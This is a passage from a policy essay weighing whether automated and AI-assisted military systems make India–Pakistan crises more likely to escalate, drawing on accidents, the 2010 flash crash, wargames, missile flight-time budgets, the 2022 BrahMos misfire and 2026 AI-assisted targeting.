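One way to test whether a state relies on a system is to imagine the conflict without it. Without its air-defence networks, India would probably have struggled more against several hundred drone attacks, and might have suffered more damage. Without its targeting applications, its artillery would have been less accurate. But as far as anyone has shown, people made the decisions to escalate. India's choice of Muridke and Bahawalpur as targets on 7 May, and of air bases on 10 May, sent political messages, and no program is known to have made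 those choices. Pakistan's turn to ballistic missiles looks equally deliberate.

Better defences may still have influenced those choices indirectly. A government whose cities and bases are mostly unharmed faces less pressure to hit back, which is the optimists' case for automated air defence. The same protection can also make a government bolder, because it expects to suffer less from retaliation. India's conduct in May 2025 is consistent with both effects, since it attacked eleven sites and then stopped on 10 May.

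No public account identifies a software error that changed the course of the fighting. This gives the sceptics some support, but the fighting lasted only four days. Even if such fighting produced a dangerous error once every ten days on average, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in four days. Either army would also be slow to publicise a mistake by its own systems, given that India took more than three weeks to admit that it had lost aircraft.

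The next conflict will involve different equipment. Clary notes that several of the weapons used in 2025 were ones that neither country had in 2019. Since the 2025 conflict, India has begun planning shared AI models for all three of its services. During that conflict, its electronic-intelligence application gave a commander the estimated location of a Pakistani gun or missile unit, and the commander decided whether to fire. If the application also recommended which weapon to fire and when, the army could still truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

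## What it means for automated systems to be unpredictable

Premise 2 is that automated systems, alone or reacting to each other, behave in ways nobody foresees. No public account of May 2025 identifies such behaviour, so the evidence has to come from accidents in other armed forces, financial markets and wargames.

People use "unpredictable" for three different problems. A system can fail when it meets something its designers did not plan for. Two systems can each work as their designers intended and still produce a result that neither side wanted. And a government may be unable to tell what its rival's machines will do, or whether a person ordered what they just did. Testing reduces failures on unfamiliar input but does much less to prevent bad interactions, because no army can test its software against the enemy's. Testing also does not help a rival determine whether a person ordered a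 particular action.

### When a system meets something new

In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line, and a software fault cut off their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, cite the incident as an example of how complex automated systems can fail. They explain that older military software follows if-then rules written by programmers. It is often more reliable than a person in the conditions the programmers expected, but it performs poorly in others because it can only follow those rules.

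Newer systems learn patterns from examples, and they can misidentify an object while reporting high confidence. India's electronic-intelligence application learned from old recordings of Pakistani radio emissions. It might misidentify a radar that Pakistan acquired last year, or an old one working in a new mode. Such errors are more likely in war, because both sides use equipment and tactics they have kept hidden.

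The best-known military case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A second safeguard, the electronic signal by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, also failed. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) adds that the signal had performed badly in many training exercises and nobody had fixed it. The army could therefore have foreseen part of this failure, but it had not foreseen that both faults would occur together and that an operator would then approve the shot.

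Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex system combine in ways that nobody can list in advance. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure leads straight to the next, people have no time to intervene. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the decisive faults and the automatic responses to them happened within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was shut and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They still had time to prevent any deaths, but a battery commander with a missile approaching has far less.

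Copies of one program are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time than people are. Suppose each of 20 air-defence batteries has a one-in-a-hundred chance of misjudging a strange object. If their errors are independent, at least one battery will get it wrong about 18 times in 100, but all 20 will practically never do so together. If they run the same software on the same radar picture, all 20 will get it wrong one time in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a neighbour that might excuse one stray missile is unlikely to excuse twenty. India's planned shared models carry this risk even if they are very accurate.

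Premise 2 is well supported on this point, because complex software sometimes fails in ways its owners did not expect. But a failure of this kind produces a single accident, and something else has to turn that accident into uncontrolled escalation.

### When two systems work as designed

In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers were using software to set their prices. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the listings and worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, just low enough to be the cheapest. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because its owner did not have a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every round, enough to take a $50 book past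 $23 million in 55 rounds. Eventually one of the sellers noticed and stepped in.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer use this episode to argue that weapons could do the same. They reason that an army whose weapons wait for a human decision will lose to one whose weapons do not, so both sides will let software handle fast reactions. In their scenario, both sides deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other during a crisis. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm fires because a sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or because a drone on the other side swerves unexpectedly. The other side's software then responds to a real attack, and the fighting spreads before an officer understands what has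 happened.

Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" of financial markets. He pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no such mechanism. Even a crude model shows what interactions between opposing military systems depend on, though it could not forecast a particular clash. EFF, an American digital-rights group, therefore went too far when it called these interactions "impossible to model".

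### The crash of 6 May 2010

The "flash war" argument takes its name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which happened on an afternoon when investors in the American markets were already nervous. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 pm a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which the company used a mixture of manual trading and more cautious programs, had taken more than five hours.

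High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. By 2:41 they held more than they wanted and started selling, often to one another. The same contracts changed hands repeatedly, which raised the trading volume. The company's program measured only volume, so it sold faster. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but their net purchases were only about 200. By then the price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

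At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, because many firms had stopped trading while they checked their data. Between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

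According to regulators, the 2010 flash crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which misled other traders' systems. His role makes the crash slightly more comparable to war, where an enemy would also try to mislead automated systems.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

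Markets trade continuously and automatically, but a strike across a border needs an order. In May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani governments chose what to strike and when, and hours passed between the main attacks. A flash war would require both countries to have authorised weapons to attack across the border without human approval, and neither is known to have done so. The most automated systems in South Asia are defensive. A battery that shoots down drones does not launch attacks in return, so it stops firing when the drones stop coming.

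Withdrawal also has different effects in a market crash and a war. In the 2010 flash crash, traders who left the market made the fall worse because the remaining sellers could find few buyers. In a war, a side that stops firing usually gives the other less reason to continue. Armies can also run out of missiles, while a trading program can sell the same contract repeatedly.

In other respects, war is worse than the 2010 flash crash. Exchanges cancelled the absurd trades afterwards, whereas deaths are irreversible. One authority in Chicago halted buyers and sellers at the same moment, but as Altmann and Sauer point out, no authority has that power over states. A government that pauses has to trust its enemy to do the same.

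Scharre himself does not expect a flash war soon. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he repeated the warning but thought that large-scale combat at machine speed might be several decades away. The next South Asian crisis will probably come sooner. A small clash between drones and air defences could still move faster than the officers in charge could respond, but people would have to decide whether to widen it.

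A fictional scenario by three American officers fits South Asia better (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018). In it, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Historians in the story cannot fully explain what caused the war. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it shows how leaders could lose control of a crisis even when humans make the decision to launch.

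### A model of blow and reply

A simple model shows which parts of the flash-war argument depend on speed. Suppose side A answers every blow with one *a* times as large, and side B answers with one *b* times as large. Each pair of replies multiplies the size of the blow by *a* × *b*, so *n* pairs multiply it by (*a* × *b*)ⁿ. The exchange grows if *a* × *b* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. These multiples are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for India and Pakistan.

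| *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | Size after seven pairs (first blow = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 12.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 1.056 | 1.46 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

In the top row, each side hits back only 20 per cent harder than it was hit, which its own public might consider moderate. After seven replies from each side, the violence has grown about thirteenfold. Those 14 replies take 84 hours if each takes six hours, but only 84 minutes if each takes six minutes.

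The formula for growth does not include speed, so whether anyone needs to step in depends on the multiples. In the bottom row, faster replies would end the fighting sooner. Where the violence grows, they leave less time to intervene. Suppose leaders would intervene once the violence reached ten times its first level. With both multiples at 1.2, that happens at the thirteenth reply, which comes after 78 hours if replies are six hours apart, or 78 minutes if they are six minutes apart. Washington could make several rounds of telephone calls in 78 hours but may not have time for one in 78 minutes. On 10 May 2025, by India's account, four hours passed between Pakistan's first attempt to reach the Indian operations chief and their conversation.

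The two middle rows show what happens close to 1. If Indian planners intend to hit back 20 per cent harder each time, and expect Pakistan to reply at 0.8 times the strength of each Indian blow, they will forecast a slow decline to three-quarters of the original level of violence. If Pakistan replies at 0.88 times, violence will rise by nearly half. An error of only a tenth in their estimate of Pakistan's response is enough to make them forecast a fall when violence will rise. No intelligence service can estimate a rival's response that precisely, so an exchange near this boundary is hard to predict whether people or machines conduct it.

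The model leaves out a great deal, including the limited supply of weapons. If each reply took six minutes and was 1.2 times as violent as the last, the violence would rise nearly 1,500-fold over the 40 replies possible in four hours. Both armies would run out of weapons long before that. The model also puts a drone raid and an attack on an air base on the same scale, though leaders may regard them as different in kind.

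People change the multiple by which they answer an attack. India and Pakistan both held back after the strikes of 10 May 2025, so both multiples fell to almost nothing within a day. A programmed multiple stays the same until somebody changes it, which is a good reason to worry about automating replies. It could still be higher or lower than the one an angry general would choose.

### When a rival cannot tell who gave the order

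Two governments that only want to reply in kind can still escalate if they judge the severity of attacks differently. In the SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) warns that attackers and their targets have little shared experience of newer kinds of operation, so they may disagree about how escalatory an act is, and this can start a spiral of escalation. The drone attacks of 8 May 2025, which India meant as a reply in kind and Pakistanis took as new aggression, fit that warning.

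Suppose, in the model, that each side matches every blow it receives but perceives it as a quarter heavier than the sender intended. Each reply is then 1.25 times as heavy as the one before, and seven pairs of replies increase the violence about 23-fold while both governments sincerely believe they are showing restraint.

Automation makes it harder to tell who or what is responsible for a military action. If Pakistani drones sent against a radar turned towards an Indian city, an officer might have redirected them, their software might have changed their route after jamming, or they might have malfunctioned. India would have to guess, and Pakistan might not know either. India would find it hard to believe a claim of malfunction, since a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same. But a government that wanted to avoid escalation could choose to accept the claim, which is harder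 to do when the other side has openly ordered a strike.

The research organisation RAND explored this kind of confusion in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China and the United States and its allies in a future conflict in East Asia. In the scenario, China had become the strongest power in the region, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. China left many battlefield decisions to machines but kept more people at the front. The United States and Japan left most decisions to people and used machines to reduce the physical risk to their troops.

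The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves. The Americans opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a fictional Chinese decision-support AI. The attack had little effect because the carrier was old-fashioned and did not depend much on the system. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

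China's AI next ordered a blockade of Japan, in which one destroyer closed one port. The American players saw no point in it, and it failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

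These were the first deaths in the game. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, killing people and damaging ships. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

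RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but the Sasakawa account of the game describes no clear moment when speed had this effect. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not see its purpose, and a slower one would have confused them just as much. People decided to sink the submarine because they had run out of patience. The account therefore gives more support to the worry that states will misread a rival's automated systems than to the argument that machine speed could cause a "flash war".

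RAND also found that, to signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This would be risky in South Asia, because a state that turns on full autonomy to show determination gives up some control over what happens next, and its rival may not notice the signal.

This was one game, and RAND called the study exploratory. No second group played the same scenario without AI, so nobody can say whether the players would have fought anyway. The AI systems did not exist, so people had to imagine how they would behave. The conflict also stayed conventional and was fought mainly at sea, between powers with far larger forces than India's and Pakistan's. The game illustrates one way a crisis might go wrong, but its results can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

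A later experiment did include a comparison. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports crisis games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups, which faced the same invented nuclear-armed rival. The rival followed a script that became more aggressive over three rounds. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other played without knowing them.

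On most measures, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure in the first round, and they gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk throughout the game. But in the third round, after heavy conventional strikes on their own country, the players who did not know about the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response. They hoped this would end the fighting and make up for what they did not know.

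CSIS treats the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. With only 29 players, though, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect, and with so many comparisons, the one significant difference might have arisen by chance. Taken at face value, the result suggests that not knowing about a rival's software does little harm during diplomacy but more once missiles are landing. Crises between India and Pakistan now reach missile strikes quickly, so the result offers them little reassurance.

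### Frightened leaders and useful uncertainty

People are also hard to predict. Few outsiders would have guessed that India would refrain from striking after the Mumbai attacks in 2008 but bomb Pakistani territory after the Pulwama attack in 2019. A machine does not panic or worry about looking weak in public, and if its rules are simple, its owner can read them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, adds that armed forces have strong reasons to avoid software that might surprise them, because they want weapons that work and that they can control. The article, which finds merit in both sides of the debate, also suggests that states worried about the survival of their nuclear forces, possibly including Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate them.

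This is a good objection to the idea that replacing a person with a program always makes a crisis less predictable. For a narrow task such as intercepting a rocket, the program is probably steadier than a person. But its rules are secret, so the fact that they are fixed does little to help the rival predict what it will do. Programs that are completely predictable individually can also be unpredictable when they interact, as the Amazon sellers' programs were.

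Governments can limit automated systems by forbidding a drone to cross a certain line, capping the number of weapons that software may release, or requiring an officer's approval for anything beyond an initial response. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center expect American policymakers to restrict autonomous weapons in a crisis over Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI is hard to understand. In a wargame reported by Breaking Defense, experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones even if China refused.

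The model gives some support to one country limiting its response alone. If India held its own multiple to 0.8, the exchange would fade as long as Pakistan's stayed below 1.25. But a country that is losing would find it hard to keep to its limit, and the limit is of little use if a commander can switch it off under fire, when it matters most. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked what the US would do if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions.

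The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that some uncertainty deters. A threat to start a nuclear war over a border post is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a state can more credibly threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war whether or not anyone chooses it. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Moving troops into a confused battle near the border can have this effect, because neither government fully controls what happens there. On this view, automation that leaders do not entirely trust might make them more careful about starting a fight. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that some states might even threaten to automate nuclear launches in order to coerce their opponents.

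The threat of uncontrolled escalation deters a rival only if the rival knows about the danger and still has time to back down. Suppose a confrontation carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster each day. After ten days the total risk is about 18 per cent, but on any of those days either government can decide that the dispute is not worth the danger. If the same risk builds up within an hour, they may not have time to make that decision. Hidden faults do not deter, because nobody knows about them beforehand.

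There is little sign that fear of losing control is restraining either government. Officials in both countries drew confidence from the May 2025 conflict. If leaders are this confident, automation can increase the danger without making them more cautious.

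## Whether automation shortens or lengthens the time to decide

The time people have to correct an error, the subject of premise 3, depends on the decision. An air-defence crew may have seconds to fire at a drone, while a general planning an air strike may have a day. A prime minister told that a nuclear missile is on its way would have a few minutes at most, because the two countries are so close, regardless of the software they use.

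### How long a missile takes

*Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates how long ballistic missiles would take to fly between India and Pakistan. Such a missile burns its fuel for about a minute, coasts in an arc under gravity alone, and takes about another minute to come down through the atmosphere. If it has just enough speed to reach its target, it coasts for roughly √(2*d*/*g*), where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 581 kilometres from Pakistan's Sargodha air base to New Delhi, the coasting takes a little under six minutes and the whole flight about eight.

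| Route | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Sargodha to New Delhi | 581 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra to Lahore | 608 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra to Karachi | 1,128 km | 10 minutes |
| Sargodha to Mumbai | 1,470 km | 11 minutes |
| Karachi area to Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 km | 13 minutes |

A missile has to fly faster to go farther, so its flight time grows only with the square root of the distance. Sargodha is about 7 per cent as far from New Delhi as American missile fields are from Russian ones, but the flight takes about a quarter as long.

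An attacker could shorten these times by using a more powerful missile than the distance requires and firing it on a low path, so that more of its speed carries it forwards. The physicists simulated a missile with roughly the range of Pakistan's Ghauri. On its longest path, it climbed to 250 kilometres and flew 1,082 kilometres in just over nine minutes. On a low path, it climbed to 54 kilometres and flew 611 kilometres in five minutes and 12 seconds.

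An analysis published by NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, gives similar flight times for newer missiles. A Shaheen would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and India's Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six. According to the analysis, a warning is extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile lands.

Cruise missiles are powered throughout their flight and can change course. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives flight times of two to five minutes for India's supersonic BrahMos to reach Pakistani territory, and ten to fifteen minutes for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles to reach India. India may not benefit from the extra minutes, because cruise missiles are harder to track in flight than ballistic missiles, as South Asian Voices' *Launching an expanded missile flight test notification regime* points out.

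### A time budget for one warning

By 2002 India had bought Green Pine, an Israeli missile-detection radar. The physicists imagined one at Ambala, an Indian air base 437 kilometres from Sargodha. The radar could not detect a launch at Sargodha because the site would be below its horizon, but a missile on the low path would climb into view after about 87 seconds. They allowed another 20 seconds of tracking to work out where the missile was heading, which left about 200 seconds for everything else.

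In the Cold War, American procedure gave a ground station 15 seconds to pass on a satellite's signal and officers three minutes to assess it. The president still had about ten minutes to decide, because Soviet missiles took half an hour to arrive. The same checks in India would use up 195 of the 200 seconds. The Americans sometimes needed longer for these checks, and in 1980 took eight minutes to establish that one warning was false.

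The detection time and the 20 seconds of tracking in the budget below come from the physicists. The other figures are invented to show where software could help. All figures are in seconds, and for simplicity, detection takes the same time on both paths.

| Step | Staff alone | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the missile climbs into radar view | 87 | 87 |
| Classification: staff track it and check that it is real | 110 | 40 |
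| Reporting: the warning reaches leaders | 45 | 20 |
| Order: the decision reaches the forces | 45 | 30 |
| **Left for deliberation, five-minute flight** | **25** | **135** |
| **Left for deliberation, eight-minute flight** | **193** | **303** |

Software cannot speed up detection, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. An infrared satellite might see it up to a minute sooner, once it had cleared the clouds. Automation saves the most time in classification, since a program can compare a track with those of known missiles, airliners and flocks of birds faster than a crew can. A program can also send the warning to a leader's screen at once, but the leader may be asleep and not see it immediately.

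In this example leaders gain 110 seconds. On the low path that is more than five times what they had, but still barely two minutes. Even if every step after the 20 seconds of tracking took no time, they would have less than three and a half minutes on the low path and a little over six on the ordinary one. India's Political Council could hardly meet in that time, let alone debate. Mian and colleagues concluded that leaders would have no time to consult or deliberate, so they would have to settle any response in advance. With better software, that conclusion is weaker for the longer flights but still holds.

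### More time to think, or faster strikes

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes how AI could give leaders longer to decide and de-escalate. A model can analyse more sensor data than a person and find patterns in it faster, so leaders might hear of a threat sooner. She adds that this depends on the model not raising false alarms, and that real nuclear crises have left little data to train it on.

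Her argument works only if processing is what delays leaders. Processing accounts for much of the delay in the budget above, but in the May 2025 conflict the two governments left hours between their main attacks, and no public account attributes those gaps to slow processing. Her argument also requires officials to trust the output enough not to spend the saved time rechecking it, and to use that time to think.

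Pessimists expect each side to use the time that automation saves to act sooner rather than deliberate longer, because it fears that the other will do the same. Suppose an air force needs an hour to prepare a strike, with staff spending 40 minutes sorting information and commanders spending 20 deciding. Software cuts the sorting to 10 minutes. If the commanders still take the full hour, they have 50 minutes to decide. If they believe that a rival with similar software will strike in 20 minutes, they have only 10, half of what they had without the software.

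This can happen only if striking first brings an advantage. The advantage is large against aircraft parked in the open, so a commander may want to strike first even if he expects the enemy to wait. It is much smaller against dug-in artillery, and two commanders who would both prefer to wait may only need reassurance that the other will too. The pessimists also have to assume that political leaders will let commanders act as fast as the software allows, which neither government did in May 2025.

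The pessimistic argument applies much better to conventional strikes than to nuclear ones. An air force that destroys a radar an hour early gives its own pilots a safer route, but a government gains little from using a nuclear weapon an hour sooner unless doing so also prevents retaliation.

Fast conventional strikes can still reduce the time available for a nuclear decision. Ganguly and Warren (2025) think India learned from the May 2025 conflict to hit military targets at the outset, and expect it to suppress Pakistan's air defences early in the next one. They warn that this may erode nuclear early warning. If Pakistan lost the radars nearest the border, it would detect a missile later, and software could not make up for the missing radar data.

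### The missile of 9 March 2022

India and Pakistan have had one real test of how people respond to an unexplained missile. On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile, which crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu.

The next day, Pakistan's military said its air force's operations centre had picked up a fast object inside India at 6:43 pm, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The object suddenly turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and fell at 6:50, damaging civilian property but killing nobody. An air force officer told reporters that it had crossed two active air routes while several airliners were in the area (The Friday Times, *Pakistan demands explanation from India over super sonic flying object*, 2022).

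Kadidal and Gairola report in *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan* that the missile flew about 200 kilometres from Sirsa, in the Indian state of Haryana. It came down about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. At its usual speed of nearly Mach 3, a BrahMos covers 200 kilometres in about four minutes, so this one probably flew more slowly or took a longer route. Pakistan's radar crews had seven minutes at most, and for part of that time the missile did not appear to be heading their way.

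India stayed silent for far longer than the missile was in flight. Kapil Kak, a retired Indian air vice marshal, thought the air force chief would have known of the mistake within five minutes. Yet India reportedly did not use the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs, according to APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications*. By ThePrint's timeline, Pakistan summoned India's envoy after 24 hours, and India made its first statement after 48. As Bukhari and Javed point out in *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, a 1991 agreement obliges each country to investigate accidental violations of the other's airspace promptly and to inform the other's air force headquarters of the results "without delay".

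In its statement, India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August, a court of inquiry instead blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them, according to Kadidal (2022). The air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missile fired because its combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. The launch happened during an exercise that inspectors were auditing, according to Businessworld's *Commanding officer, others to blame for accidentally firing BrahMos missile into Pakistan*.

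Pakistan did not fire back. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell lists the signs of an accident. India had fired one missile rather than dozens, it carried no warhead, and there were no Indian troop movements or intercepted messages of the kind that would accompany an attack. He also thinks both countries were exceptionally fortunate that the accident did not happen during a crisis.

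Saima Sial, writing for the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that the result could have been catastrophic if AI-driven Pakistani defences had been able to respond on their own. That depends on the response. A system that could only launch interceptors might have destroyed the BrahMos over farmland or hit one of the airliners nearby. Killing its passengers would have caused a serious crisis, but Pakistan would not have attacked India.

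An automatic counterstrike would have been much worse. Suppose Pakistani software had fired a subsonic cruise missile at Sirsa at 6:45 pm. Given the flight times above, it would have arrived between 6:55 and 7:00. If Kak is right, India's air force chief would have known of the accident by about 6:48. That would have left 7 to 12 minutes for India to warn Pakistan and for Pakistan to destroy its missile in flight, if it could. In reality, India took two days to say anything in public. There is no public sign that either country has such a system, but the example shows how an automatic reply could make an ordinary bureaucratic delay fatal.

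If Pakistan had had better automated tracking, with people still deciding what to do, the software might have detected the turn sooner, identified the object as a BrahMos and estimated where it would land. It could also have warned the airliners. The estimate would have been provisional, because a cruise missile can turn again. No radar track could have shown whether the missile carried a warhead or whether anyone had ordered the launch.

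Better tracking would therefore have saved a minute or two without answering the most important question, which was whether the missile was an attack. In peacetime, Pakistani officers could answer it from the absence of other military activity. In a crisis, Indian troops would already be moving and Indian commanders would be talking constantly, so the same missile would look much more like an attack. In either case, a telephone call from India would help more than a faster computer.

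### A thousand targets in a day

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI-assisted targeting comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. The forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Anthropic's Claude model helped with the analysis.

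Strikes on the first day came about every 86 seconds on average. At that rate, one strike on each of the nine sites that India attacked on 7 May 2025 would have taken about 13 minutes in total.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or even days. He told reporters that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot, and that the purpose was to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", DefenseScoop reported. This is close to what the pessimists predict, though he seems to have been seeking an advantage, since there was little reason to fear that Iran's targeting software was faster.

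One figure from the war supports the optimists. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to 2 or 3 seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes sooner has more time to fly around it. But the same kind of software also gave Iran less time between strikes.

The strike rate does not show how long people spent on each target. A hypothetical staff of 50 officers, each working 12 hours on the first day, could have given each of 1,000 targets 36 minutes of one person's attention, and planners may have approved many targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, considers the time for review "exceedingly small", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned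 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry. O'Connor cites press reports that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If the reports are right, speed was only part of the problem, because people had been warned and did not act. But speed makes it harder to learn from a mistake. If a fault produces one wrong target in every hundred, a force striking 1,000 targets a day will hit ten wrong ones before it has had a day to assess the damage.

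The war also shows that fast targeting does not guarantee a quick victory. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. That should discourage Indian planners from expecting software to deliver a short, decisive campaign.

The Iranian case has serious limits as evidence about India and Pakistan. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American commanders did not have to worry, as Indian commanders would, that their strikes would provoke a nuclear reply. A thousand strikes in a day could begin to destroy a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces, which is one of the conditions that General Kidwai listed for nuclear use. India also has fewer aircraft and missiles than the United States, and in May 2025 it chose its few targets partly for the messages they sent. The war with Iran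 shows that software can remove a bottleneck in targeting, but in South Asia, fear of nuclear war and a limited supply of weapons would still keep the pace of strikes down.

### When minutes matter less than hours

Every second of warning matters under a launch-on-warning posture, but there is no public evidence that either India or Pakistan relies on one. SIPRI notes that India keeps most of its warheads in storage, so minutes saved or lost may matter less than hours.

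The objection is strong. Outsiders do not know how long India or Pakistan would need to assemble its weapons, but if it took six hours, the 110 seconds that software saved in the time budget would be about 0.5 per cent of that. A government that planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards could still use a few minutes' warning to get its leaders to shelter or its aircraft off the ground, but it would not have to decide on nuclear retaliation before the missile landed.

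If Pakistan's weapons take six hours to ready, the speed of the conventional war matters more. If the two air forces exchanged strikes every six hours, Pakistan's leaders might see one more round in that time. If software let India strike every hour, they might see six rounds, any of which might hit a base or depot they were counting on. They would have to reconsider their decision repeatedly, with damage reports from one round still arriving as the next began. The optimists' argument seems most useful here, because faster assessment software could help the leaders keep up.

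Postures can also change. In 2003 Mian and colleagues argued that military organisations which acquire early-warning systems tend to push leaders towards launch on warning. More than twenty years after India bought the Green Pine radar, there is no public sign that it has adopted that posture, which suggests that leaders can resist the pressure. But India no longer seems to store all its warheads separately from their launchers, and Sial fears that AI-assisted warning will tempt it towards launch on warning.

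The time budget suggests how that temptation might arise. An American Minuteman missile needs about three minutes to launch once the order arrives. If India's missiles were as quick, its leaders would have 13 seconds to decide in an eight-minute attack if they had no software to help, and 123 seconds if they did. No sensible planner would base a nuclear posture on 13 seconds. Two minutes is long enough to make launch on warning look feasible, though it is far too short to judge whether a warning is real.

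## False alarms, deception and trust in machine output

Even with hours to think, leaders can give a warning too much or too little weight. Premise 4 begins with the claim that people defer to machine output. Deference is a mistake only when people trust the output more than they should, so we need to ask how much trust an alarm deserves.

### What one alarm is worth

A sensor might catch 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack, or about once in three years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, ten million such days would bring 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them. It would also give 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of its 10,989 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

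If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, the chance that the alarm is real is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

In a crisis, *p* might be 1 in 100, and the same alarm would then be real about 91 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but with any imperfect sensor, a leader should give the same alarm more weight in a crisis than in a quiet month.

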